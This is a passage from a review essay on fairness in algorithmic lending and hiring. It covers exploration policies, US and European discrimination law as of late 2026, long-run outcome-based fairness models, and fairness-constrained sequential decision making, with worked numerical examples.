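Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Compared with that figure, their share of interviews was a third as large under the ordinary model and nearly twice as large under UCB. Exploring led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the ordinary model. Over time, however, the estimates were too noisy to show a significant difference between the two algorithms, and both did far better than the recruiters.

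These hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting, which would give misleading estimates if recruiters had noticed something about applicants that isn't in the data. They could test for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had noticed such things, the strictest ones should have approved only the strongest candidates for interviews. But the people they approved were no more likely to be hired than the people lenient recruiters approved.

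Li and colleagues found no evidence that either algorithm learned during the 16 months of real data, so those data don't show exploration correcting a mistaken belief. One reason is that each algorithm could learn only about candidates whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Exploration did have this effect in a simulation where Black applicants' chance of being hired if interviewed gradually rose to 100%. UCB detected the change much sooner than the ordinary model. In simulations where a minority group's hiring prospects fell, UCB selected far fewer of its members, so unlike a quota, it offers no lasting protection.

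The researchers measured applicants' quality by whether the company hired them. If its managers were biased in interviews, both algorithms would have learned to favor the applicants those managers preferred. The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired, too few to tell whether this had happened.

### A simulated lender

Lee and colleagues tested exploration on a simulated bank with 20,000 applicants. They modeled three uncertainties: whether the bank's current rule is the best available, how precise its prediction is for each applicant, and what rejected applicants would have done with a loan.

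The bank clearly accepts some applicants and clearly rejects others, and explores only in between. Lee and colleagues compare three ways of choosing whom to explore:

- at random within that middle region
- by a draw that favours people with a higher predicted chance of repaying
- at random among people whose 95% confidence interval includes the approval threshold

A fourth method trains the model on an objective that also counts the predicted results of loans the bank refused, without setting anyone aside for exploration.

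The simulation runs for ten quarters according to the text, but the list of settings gives eight rounds. With no bias in the data, all methods performed about equally well. With moderate bias in applicants' past circumstances and in the recorded outcomes, the fourth method greatly reduced the gaps between groups. The three exploration rules gave nearly the same results as a bank that didn't explore.

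This may be because the simulated bank sees every applicant's outcome in the first quarter, so it starts without the gap in its data that exploration is meant to fill. Another possible reason is that where the recorded outcomes are biased, exploring only collects more biased outcomes.

The fourth method's success is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues define the bank's utility so that refusing someone who would have repaid lowers it. In their printed training objective, such a refusal raises the total instead, and the model can increase that total by predicting higher repayment among the people it refuses. Some of the improvement could come from these inflated predictions. The main text reports little or no loss of profit, but in the appendix, the method is consistently the least profitable. It also had the largest gaps of any method when the data misstated applicants' resources. In the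 same appendix, the rule that favours likely repayers earned the most in nearly every setting, so some exploration may at least pay for itself.

### Treating similar people differently

A lottery can give a loan to one of two identical applicants and refuse the other. Lee and colleagues consider this a serious objection to lotteries in high-stakes decisions such as lending and employment, and add that customers may not accept chance as a fair reason for refusal. People's judgments of a random procedure depend partly on how familiar it is.

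The semi-logistic policy partly answers the objection. It approves everyone the model would approve and randomizes only among applicants whom a hard cutoff would refuse. It also treats applicants near the cutoff more alike in one respect. A hard cutoff gives a person just above the line a 100% chance of approval and a person just below it none, while the semi-logistic policy gives the second person nearly 50%. Whether this counts as similar treatment depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or the decisions they receive, and an applicant who is refused while an identical applicant gets the loan will probably care about the decision.

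Exploration doesn't have to be random, either. Kilbertus and colleagues note that a bank could approve every tenth applicant of some type, and UCB picks the highest score. Such rules replace chance with a reason that the bank can state in advance, though an applicant rejected for being ninth may find that reason no more persuasive than a coin toss.

The benefits may also arrive too late. Lee and colleagues point out that in the Florida experiment, the exploring policies took about 50 rounds to overtake the deterministic one. If a bank updated its policy every quarter, 50 rounds would take more than 12 years. This comparison is loose because a round can contain any number of applicants. Still, early applicants would bear the burdens of a policy that mainly helps later ones.

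### Discrimination law in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that harms one group more. European law has similar categories, called direct and indirect discrimination. A lottery that ignores protected traits seems unlikely to count as disparate treatment. An exploration bonus that uses race as an input, as the main version of UCB in the hiring study does, is much more exposed to that claim. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm's inputs reduced the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%.

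In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, rewrote the lending regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the new version removes liability for disparate impact. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

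After the change, a bank that approves some rejected applicants by a neutral lottery no longer risks liability under this regulation if the results happen to favour one group, but a bank whose hard cutoff excludes a group has lost a legal reason to explore. Because of the regulation's wording about intention, a bank's reason for exploring could also matter. A regulator might treat a bonus for unusual applicants as a proxy if the bank adopted it to approve more members of a minority. A bank that adopted the same bonus to find profitable customers would have a better defence.

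The rule also restricts a more direct way for lenders to gather repayment data on a group they had previously excluded, which is to run a special-purpose credit programme for that group. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. Governments and non-profit lenders may still do so.

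Courts could still overturn these changes. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026 but didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21. Both sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second case on October 29, according to an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The rule was still in force in early November (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*, 2026).

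The law is less clear in Europe. Indirect discrimination is a separate ground for complaint, so even a neutral exploration rule could be challenged if its effects were uneven. Lee and colleagues write that giving different outcomes to people with similar features could, on some criteria, breach European non-discrimination law. The result would depend largely on the context and on whom a court accepted as a legitimate comparison. They describe the legal status of such learning systems in credit and insurance as unclear and leave the question to further legal analysis.

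### When an approval does harm

An unsuccessful interview takes up a few hours of a job applicant's time, but an unpaid loan can leave a borrower in debt with a damaged credit record. About two-thirds of the micro-loans that Monedo approved at random in Spain defaulted. Many of those borrowers might have borrowed elsewhere if Monedo had refused them, so the data don't show how many ended up worse off.

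Wei suggests including the borrower's gains and losses in the break-even rate c, which is L/(G + L) when a repaid loan is worth G in total and a default costs L. With only the bank's gain of 0.25 and loss of 0.75, c is 0.75. If a repaid loan is also worth 0.25 to the borrower and a default costs the borrower 1.25, c rises to 2/2.5, or 0.80, and the bank should explore less. If the borrower instead gains 0.75 from repayment, perhaps because the loan pays for a house, and loses 0.75 from default, c falls to 0.60. Some loans that lose the bank money would then be worth making. Wei concedes that the borrower's gains and losses are harder to quantify than the bank's.

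Good average results can hide severe losses for a few people. The semi-logistic policy limits these losses somewhat, because it seldom approves applicants with very low scores. In bail decisions, some of the harm would fall on victims of new crimes, who have no part in the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that "not all exploring policies may be (equally) acceptable to society" and call for a wider ethical debate before courts randomise any decisions.

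## The case for judging fairness by long-run outcomes

A loan that ends in default hurts the borrower whether the bank made it to gather data or to satisfy a fairness constraint. Some researchers therefore judge a policy more by its long-run effect on the population than by whether its approval rates are equal across groups today. Their evidence consists of theorems and simulations. Several of the simulations start from real credit scores, but the researchers had to assume how loans change those scores.

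### The outcome curve

The argument goes back to the credit-score model by Liu and colleagues. If P(x) is the share of a group with score x, π(x) is their chance of approval and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score, then the group's average score changes by

Δμ = Σₓ P(x) × π(x) × Δ(x).

Suppose the bank approves people from the highest score down. The outcome curve plots Δμ against the share of the group approved. It rises as long as the next borrower gains from a loan on average, then falls.

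Suppose the bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.75. Repayment again adds 50 points and default subtracts 100, so borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Group B has four kinds of members.

| Share of group B | Chance of repaying | Expected change in a borrower's score | Change in B's average if the bank approves everyone down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
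| 10% | 0.90 | +35 | +3.5 |
| 10% | 0.70 | +5 | +4.0 |
| 30% | 0.60 | −10 | +1.0 |
| 50% | 0.40 | −40 | −19.0 |

A bank that only wants profit approves the top 10% of group B, and the group's average rises by 3.5 points. The average would rise most at an approval rate of 20%. Above 25%, the group gains less than it would from the profit-maximising policy, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above 52.5%, its average falls, which they call active harm.

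In this model, a profit-maximising bank can't cause active harm as long as the repayment rate it needs to break even is higher than the rate borrowers need to gain points on average. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because a default costs a bank the amount it lent, while a repaid loan earns it only the interest. The assumption could fail for a lender that charges very high interest. If such a lender broke even at a 50% repayment rate, it would profit from lending to people with a 60% chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by 10 points on average.

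### When a fairness constraint helps or harms

Now suppose that 60% of group A have a 0.90 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.40 chance. Without a constraint, the bank approves 60% of A and 10% of B. Under demographic parity, it must approve both groups at the same rate, and the most profitable rate depends on how many applicants come from B. Under equality of opportunity, it must approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and the most profitable share also depends on how many applicants come from B.

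| Group B's share of applicants | B's approval rate under demographic parity | Change in B's average | B's approval rate under equality of opportunity | Change in B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | −3.0 | 50% | +1.0 |
| 40% | 50% | +1.0 | 50% | +1.0 |
| 60% | 20% | +4.0 | 20% | +4.0 |

When group B is small, demographic parity leads the bank to make bad loans there so that it can keep its good customers in A. These extra approvals turn a gain of 3.5 points for group B into a loss of 3. When B is the majority, the bank cuts its lending in A to 20% instead, and B gets exactly the loans that help it most. Liu and colleagues prove that either constraint can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

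Equality of opportunity does less damage in the first row, but it isn't always the less harmful constraint, and it can even reduce lending to the worse-off group. Suppose 20% of B have a 0.95 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.05 chance, while half of A have a 0.80 chance and half have a 0.60 chance. A profit-maximising bank approves 20% of B and 50% of A. It therefore lends to 83% of the people in B who would repay, but only 57% of those in A. If the groups are equally large, the most profitable way to equalise these shares is to cut B's approval rate to about 14%.

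Constraints look better when the bank underestimates a group. In the table's middle row, demographic parity reduces B's gain from 3.5 points to 1.0. But if the bank thought everyone in B was 20 percentage points less likely to repay than they are, it would approve nobody there without a constraint. Demographic parity would then lead it to approve the top 10% of B, and B would gain 3.5 points instead of nothing.

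A bank that knows how loans affect scores can also aim at the outcome directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while capping lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve 20% of group B. With B making up 20% of all applicants, this would cost about 1% of the bank's profit and raise B's average score by 4 points, whereas demographic parity would cost 23% of profit and lower B's average by 3 points.

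Liu and colleagues tested their theory on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that the results matched it under several assumptions about profits and score changes. The data show how repayment rates vary with credit score, but not how a loan changes a borrower's score.

### What longer simulations changed

Liu and colleagues followed the population for only one round, reasoning that banks revise their policies and that the wider economy may matter more over longer periods. D'Amour, Srinivasan and others simulated a similar lending model for 100 steps in *Fairness Is Not Static*, and Srinivasan (2020) describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym*.

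A bank that enforced equality of opportunity at every step lent too freely to the disadvantaged group, as the one-round model had predicted. The gap in credit scores became wider than under a profit-maximising bank, but the disadvantaged group received significantly more loans. So whether the constraint harmed the group depends on whether loans or credit scores better measure its welfare.

The simulations also showed that a constraint can hold at every step and fail over the whole period. Suppose the bank approves 50% of good borrowers in both groups in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 900 in the second, and group B has 900 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 86% of A's good borrowers and only 54% of B's.

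### Judging each policy on its own population

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such effects, which they called performative prediction. Gohar and colleagues describe it as the study of predictions that influence the very thing they predict. If D(θ) is the population that results from using policy θ, and L(φ, D) is the loss from applying policy φ to population D, two kinds of policy matter:

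- a stable policy has the lowest loss on the population it produces, so L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(θ)) for every other policy φ
- an optimal policy has the lowest loss when each policy faces its own population, so L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(φ)) for every φ

A bank that keeps retraining may settle on a stable policy that is far from optimal. Suppose that under a strict policy, the population becomes one on which strict lending earns 5 and lenient lending would earn 4. Under a lenient policy, it becomes one on which lenient lending earns 8 and strict lending would earn 7. A bank that starts out strict will see no reason to change, although it could earn 8 by being lenient once the population had changed.

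Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, apply this idea to the choice between profit and fairness. They consider a bank that sets a separate cutoff for each group by minimising

(1 − λ) × (the bank's loss) + λ × (unfairness)

on existing data, where the weight λ runs from 0 to 1. Each weight gives a policy that can't improve on either goal without doing worse on the other. But this is true only of the pre-deployment population. The bank's lending then changes people's scores, and the same cutoffs produce a post-deployment loss and a post-deployment level of unfairness on the changed population. A fairer policy dominates a less fair one if it is at least as good on both post-deployment measures and better on one. For this to happen, the fairer policy must gain at least as much profit from changing the population as it gave up on the original data,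 without losing its advantage in fairness.

This can happen because lending to applicants near the cutoff costs the bank almost nothing. The bank expects to break even on a loan to someone whose chance of repaying is exactly 0.75. Suppose repaying raises that person's chance of repaying the next loan to 0.80, which is worth 0.05 to the bank. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. Approving them now therefore adds an average of 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 to the next round's profit, while refusing them adds nothing. Approving applicants slightly below the cutoff costs very little and brings nearly the same benefit.

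The comparison leaves out what the bank loses on the loans that change the population, because post-deployment loss doesn't include it. This omission hardly matters for a very small change in the cutoff, since those loans nearly break even, but it could reverse the result for a large change.

### Raising the worst-off group or closing the gap

The result also depends on how the bank measures unfairness. Suppose it refuses 40% of applicants in A and 70% in B. Egalitarian fairness, which corresponds to demographic parity, measures the difference between these rates, which is 30 percentage points. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, measures only the worse-off group's rate, which is 70%. If the bank refused 70% of A as well, egalitarian unfairness would fall to zero but Rawlsian unfairness would stay at 70%.

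Under Rawlsian fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that putting more weight on fairness never lowers any group's approval rate. If a disadvantaged applicant at the bank's break-even point would be less costly to the bank after being approved than after being refused, then every weight below some positive level is dominated. In that case, even a bank that cares only about post-deployment profit would be wrong to ignore fairness or give it very little weight.

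Under egalitarian fairness, the bank also tightens its cutoff for the advantaged group and loses some good customers there. A fairer policy dominates only if the bank gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group, since that would open a gap in the opposite direction.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants based on the FICO data, 88% of them white and 12% Black. A default cost the bank five times what a repaid loan earned, and it lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. The profit-maximising cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. The researchers also examined lending under Rawlsian fairness.

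| Points gained after repayment | Weight on fairness below which every policy is dominated | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The cutoff for white applicants didn't change. The more a repaid loan helped borrowers, the further the bank could lower its cutoff for Black applicants without raising its post-deployment loss. These changes are large, so the loans that the comparison leaves out matter.

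Egalitarian fairness had a different effect on the same data, with repayment worth 75 points. It raised the cutoff for white applicants from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. Because most applicants were white, the bank's losses on them outweighed its gains from Black applicants, and its post-deployment loss was lowest when it put no weight on fairness.

In the simulation, a refusal also lowers a person's score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed no change. This doesn't affect the bank's results in the table, since people it refused once stay refused and cost it nothing. But it makes loans look better for applicants. With repayment worth 75 points, someone with a 45% chance of repaying has a slightly higher expected score after a loan than after a refusal. If refusals didn't lower scores, that person would need a 67% chance of repaying for the loan to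 be better.

### How a bank can gain while applicants lose

A lower post-deployment loss doesn't always mean that borrowers are doing better. Some institutions judge their models by accuracy, which counts it as an error to approve someone who defaults or to refuse someone who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show that lending can reduce these errors by making people less creditworthy.

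Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, so a bank that refuses them has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the bank lends to them and they default, suppose their chance of repaying another loan falls to 20%. The bank can then refuse them with only a 20% chance of error. If they repay, their chance stays at 50%, and so does the bank's chance of error. On average, the bank's chance of error in the next round falls from 50% to 35%, even though such loans help no borrowers and hurt half of them.

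Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with an extreme case in which repayment never raised scores and default lowered them by 150 points. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants became less likely to repay, and the bank's profit never improved. But the bank's accuracy improved, as did fairness as measured by approvals, so a regulator who saw only accuracy and approval rates would have judged the policy a success.

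### Is the cost of fairness temporary?

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, argue that much of the conflict between fairness and profit comes from looking only one step ahead. They call a bank's lending policy fair if the gap between two groups' average scores stays below a tolerance after the bank makes its loans. The price of fairness is the share of profit the bank gives up to be fair in the worst case. If the best policy in that case earns 100 and the best fair policy earns 20, the price is 0.8.

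In a single round, the price can approach 1 as the tolerance approaches zero. This remains true when the groups start out nearly identical, as long as the bank never makes loans that are expected both to lose money and to lower the borrower's score.

Jabbari and Wang recommend an investment policy for lending over many rounds. The bank lends to people whose scores should rise, even if it expects to lose money on them at first. As their scores rise, they become profitable, and if they reach the top score, the early losses are small compared with the later profits. Jabbari and Wang call the initial loss a "down payment" and add that the lender must be able to absorb it.

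Their theorem for ordinary lending needs strong assumptions, though. The bank must stop lending to anyone who defaults, and everyone it might lend to must have a chance of defaulting no higher than β/(N × the top score), where β measures group A's head start and N is a large constant. With a head start of 10 points on a 100-point scale and N = 10, that limit is 1%. For a bank that breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.75, the people worth investing in have repayment rates between 0.67 and 0.75. At least a quarter of them would default, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the gap narrows by at least β/2.

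A simulation with a million people gives some support for the investment policy even when these assumptions don't all hold. Repayment rates rose in a straight line with scores, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. Over 100 rounds, the investment policy still earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit and either of two policies that enforced fairness at each step. It also reduced the gap between the groups.

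In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) found a lasting cost when they simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on US income data. Repaid loans made people wealthier, and groups that were wealthier or had received more approvals applied more often. The researchers used a learning algorithm to balance profit against different measures of fairness while accounting for how its policy affected future applications.

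| What the lender pursued | Total profit (millions) | Final gap in average wealth | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and equality of opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The equality of opportunity constraint changed little because the lender met it early, after which it no longer affected the lender's decisions. Men started out wealthier, applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying. Equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants became less meaningful as women made up a smaller share of those applicants. Penalising the wealth gap affected the lender's decisions throughout the simulation, but cost it a third of its profit.

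Equality of opportunity also left more people without a loan. Under the versions that Palit and colleagues tried, 15% to 26% of each group never received one, whereas almost everyone received one when the lender pursued equal wealth. Another objective, which aimed to raise the approval rate for creditworthy applicants in whichever group had the lower rate, had an average wealth gap of only 208. But the standard deviation across ten runs was 1,329, so the gap was much larger in some runs.

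Much of the disagreement about cost probably comes from different assumptions about whether loans make people better borrowers. In Jabbari and Wang's model, a higher score means a higher chance of repaying, so the bank eventually profits from the people it invested in. Palit and colleagues kept each person's chance of default fixed, so their lender could make people wealthier but not more reliable, and it had no later profits to offset its losses. Evidence on how first loans affect later repayment would help settle the disagreement.

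### When fair decisions now lead to equal gains later

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, find that the long-term value of constraints on individual decisions depends on the constraint and on the groups, whereas *Simulating Eutopia* might suggest that such constraints have none. Their long-term standard, qualification gain parity, requires a policy to raise the average qualifications of both groups equally over the whole period. Their short-term standard, benefit fairness, requires people who would gain equally from a loan to have the same chance of getting one.

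They divide any difference in the groups' gains into three parts. The direct effect comes from the immediate gains from loans. The delayed effect arises because earlier decisions put people in different circumstances. The spurious effect is the difference that would exist if the bank refused everybody. Benefit fairness removes the direct effect if potential gains are distributed the same way in both groups.

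If the groups differ, the two standards can conflict. Suppose half of group A would gain 10 points from a loan and half would gain 2, while in group B a fifth would gain 10 and the rest would gain 2. A bank that lends only to those who would gain 10 satisfies benefit fairness, but the average gain is 5 points in A and 2 in B. Lending to everyone in B would raise its average only to 3.6. To equalise the average gains, the bank would have to refuse some people in A who would benefit as much as people it approves in B.

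Lear and Zhang tested their methods in D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulator, with repayment rates estimated from two loan datasets. Their algorithms reduced the difference in gains more than three existing methods did. Adding benefit fairness usually lowered profit. Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed effect, which suggests a bank may find it easier to equalise the immediate benefits of its loans than their later consequences.

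Equal gains preserve any gap that existed at the start. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version of their standard that counts the initial gap and so requires the disadvantaged group to gain more.

### Results that depend on the assumed dynamics

The most serious weakness of this approach is that its conclusions depend on researchers' assumptions about how people respond to loans, and researchers disagree about the basic facts.

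| Model | After repayment | After default | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises | Score falls | No change on average |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, main FICO tests | Score rises by 37.5 to 150 | Score falls by 150 | Score falls by 50 |
| Jabbari and Wang | Score rises | Score falls | No change |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change | No change |

In Palit and colleagues' simulation, defaulting doesn't reduce a borrower's wealth, so lending to almost everyone can only make people wealthier. This may largely explain why the equal-wealth objective succeeds. If defaulting did reduce a borrower's wealth, the same objective could lead the lender to refuse many of the people it now approves.

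A policy may also change how hard people try. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 study that distinguished a "leg-up" effect, in which approval helps people become better qualified, from a "lack of motivation" effect, in which people who expect approval make less effort. A fairness constraint helped only when the leg-up effect was stronger. The study concluded that the same constraint "can have opposite impact depending on the underlying problem scenarios".

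A shrinking gap can even be a bad sign. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* found in simulations that an unconstrained lender could appear to become fairer because disadvantaged applicants had stopped applying.

Defenders reply that a bank that ignores dynamics is still making assumptions about them. A constraint fitted to today's data protects people in the future only if loans have no effect on them, and that assumption is less plausible than most of the models above. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee what a constraint will do without a model of delayed outcomes. They add that their approach requires knowing only how decisions affect outcomes, while many causal theories of discrimination also require knowing how race or gender affects every other variable.

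When the bank's loss is measured as lost profit, Valdrighi and colleagues' argument for approving people just below the cutoff requires only that repayment makes borrowers more reliable. How far to lower the cutoff depends on how much more reliable they become. A bank could try to learn this from its own lending, but it would then be changing people's lives with a model it knew to be incomplete.

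### The choice of outcome and horizon

Even with better data, someone would still have to decide which outcome matters. The simulations by D'Amour and colleagues produced opposite results for loans and credit scores, and other researchers would measure neither. Gohar and colleagues review several standards based on effort, one of which compares how much rejected people in each group would have to improve to be approved. If the average rejected applicant is 20 points below the cutoff in group A and 60 points below it in group B, the policy is unfair by this standard, even if approval rates are equal.

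The number of rounds a bank plans for can also reverse its decision. Suppose an applicant has a 0.70 chance of repaying, each repayment raises that chance by 0.10, and the bank stops lending after a default. The bank expects to lose 0.05 on the first loan. The second adds 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, since the bank makes it only if the applicant repaid the first. The third adds 0.56 × 0.15 = 0.084. The expected total is −0.015 after two rounds and 0.069 after three, so the bank would approve this applicant if it planned for three rounds but not if it planned for two.

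A supporter of long-run fairness could respond that every standard involves such choices, and that a rule based only on today's approval rates has a horizon of zero. If a bank or regulator names the outcome and the period in advance, others can at least object to those choices.

### Present losses for future gains

Even if everyone agreed on a horizon, the people who benefit by the end may not be the ones who were harmed along the way. In the example above, 30 of every 100 applicants default on their first loan and never get another. The bank recovers its losses from the 70 who repay, but the 30 who default are left with damaged credit records. In the earlier table, demographic parity raised group B's average by 4 points, but the bank also refused two-thirds of the good customers in group A whom it would otherwise have approved.

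The constraints themselves offer some protection. Valdrighi and colleagues show that Rawlsian fairness never raises either group's cutoff, so a bank that adopts it doesn't have to refuse anyone it would have approved before. A bank that follows Liu and colleagues' outcome-based rule stops lending when the next borrower would lose points on average, and Jabbari and Wang's investment policy has a similar limit.

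But these limits apply only to averages. A borrower with a 0.70 chance of repaying gains 5 points on average under the score changes assumed earlier, but three in ten such borrowers lose 100. To protect those who default as well, a lender would have to make default less harmful or give up some of the loans that raise the group's average.

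## Can a fairness constraint hold while its effects are still being learned?

To choose a lending policy for its long-run outcomes, a bank needs to know how loans affect borrowers, and it may have to learn this from its own lending. In the meantime, it has to obey a fairness constraint without knowing which policies satisfy it. Researchers have applied methods from safe exploration to this problem. How well these methods work depends mostly on whether the bank starts with at least one policy it knows to be fair.

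### How fairness differs from physical safety

A safety constraint usually limits the expected harm from a single run, such as damage to a rover, while a fairness constraint keeps the disparity between two groups within a small tolerance ε.

A rover that drives into a crater has plainly failed, but approving one applicant from group A and refusing one from group B is almost no evidence of whether a bank treats the groups unequally. If the bank approves about half of each group, it needs about 190 applicants from each to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, so an unfair policy will have decided nearly 400 cases by then.

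The bank can also break the constraint without making anybody worse off. If it finds good borrowers in A whom it used to refuse and starts lending to them, the gap may grow past ε although nothing has changed for B. An improvement like this never violates a cap on damage.

A bank that refuses every applicant satisfies demographic parity perfectly, but it withholds from both groups the benefit that the constraint was meant to share between them. Parking is often an acceptable fallback for a rover because the purpose of its constraint is to avoid damage.

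The two kinds of constraint are mathematically similar, though. Suppose 80% of applicants come from group A and 20% from group B. If each approval in A adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to a score and each approval in B subtracts 1/0.2 = 5, the average score per applicant equals the gap in approval rates. The bank can then treat fairness as two ordinary cost constraints that keep this average between −ε and ε. Small groups make the estimated gap noisier, since each approval in B moves the estimate four times as far as one in A.

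### Finding the best fair policy when the effects are known

Wen and colleagues developed this idea for MDPs in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, the revised version of *Fairness with Dynamics*. Their measure of benefit covers an applicant's whole future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first decision about a person has a weight of 10%, the second 9%, the third 8.1% and so on. Suppose the bank approves half of each group the first time people apply, but refusals do more damage in B, and it approves 60% of A and 20% of B from then on. The policy is fair on first applications, but the gap in benefit between the groups over the whole future is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

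Searching for the best fair policy directly is hard because each early decision changes which states people reach later. Wen and colleagues avoid this by working with λ(s, a), the weighted share of all decisions in which the applicant is in state s and the bank takes action a. The bank's problem is then to

maximise Σ λ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to two conditions:

- for every state s′, Σₐ λ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) D(s′) + γ Σ λ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)
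- |(1/p_A) Σ λ(s, a) ρ(s, a) over A − (1/p_B) Σ λ(s, a) ρ(s, a) over B| ≤ ε.

Here R is the bank's profit, ρ is the applicant's benefit, D(s′) is the share of people who start in state s′, P gives the chances of moving between states, and p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. The first condition requires that everyone in a state either started there or moved there. The second is the fairness constraint.

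Both conditions and the objective are linear in λ, so a computer can solve the problem exactly in polynomial time. The shares also determine the policy. For example, if approvals of people in some state make up 3% of all decisions and refusals of them make up 1%, the policy approves 75% of people in that state. The method works only if the number of states is finite and people never change groups.

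The best fair policy may have to be random. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, members of the majority get an average benefit of 1/2 whatever the decision-maker does, and members of the minority get 0 or 1 depending on a single decision, so only a coin toss gives both groups the same average benefit. In another example, no policy is fair. But if a person's benefit depends only on the decision, such as whether they get a loan, a fair policy always exists because the bank can give everyone the same chance.

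### The loan simulation

Wen and colleagues tested the value of planning ahead on simulated applicants based on FICO data. In their model, each refusal lowers a person's expected chance of repaying. The bank is also risk-averse, so it penalises uncertain estimates. The researchers gave minority applicants shorter loan records.

The comparison covered four policies and used a tolerance of 0.1. The race-blind policy had no fairness constraint. The static policy met its constraint on the assumption that decisions don't change the population, while the dynamic policy accounted for how they do. The conservative policy ignored the applicant's state and gave everyone the same chance of a loan.

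| Policy | Bank's reward under demographic parity | Disparity | Bank's reward under equality of opportunity | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Static | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Dynamic | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Under demographic parity, the dynamic policy cut the disparity by three-quarters and reduced the bank's reward by about 0.3%. Most of that improvement came from the constraint itself, since the static policy had already reduced the disparity to 0.14. Under equality of opportunity, planning ahead made almost no difference. The researchers set the harm from refusals, the bank's dislike of risk and the lengths of the records by hand, and other choices could widen or narrow the gap between static and dynamic policies.

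The conservative policy reduces the bank's reward by about 4%, which seems surprisingly little. The loss is probably small because the researchers set the interest rate so that the average applicant was profitable, so a bank could do well by lending to nearly everyone. If only 66% of applicants would repay and the bank needed 75% to break even, the best policy that ignores applicants' states would be to refuse them all.

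These results come from planning with a known model. For this test, the researchers used a more general search method that tries many policies on simulated applicants and discards the unfair ones. It then looks for better policies near the most rewarding of the rest. A real bank would have to learn from real applicants, and the simulation didn't test whether a bank could do that fairly.

### Exploring by coin toss

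Wen and colleagues propose a simple plan for a bank that doesn't know how its decisions affect people. The bank first decides every application by a coin toss. Both groups then have the same chance of a loan, so the policy is fair from the first applicant, whatever the effects turn out to be. It also satisfies equality of opportunity, even though the bank can't yet tell who is qualified. After enough applicants, the bank estimates how people move between states, solves for the best fair policy and uses it from then on.

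Because the bank's estimates contain errors, it must hold the learned policy to a stricter limit than the constraint sets. If the constraint allows a disparity of 0.1, the bank looks for policies whose estimated disparity is at most 0.05, leaving the rest as a margin for error. With high probability, the constraint then holds both during and after exploration.

The theorem asks for a great many applicants. Each applicant counts as one episode of T decisions, and the number of episodes of coin tossing is

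N₀ = 128 T⁴ |S|² R² ln(2|S|²|A|/δ) / (q² ε²).

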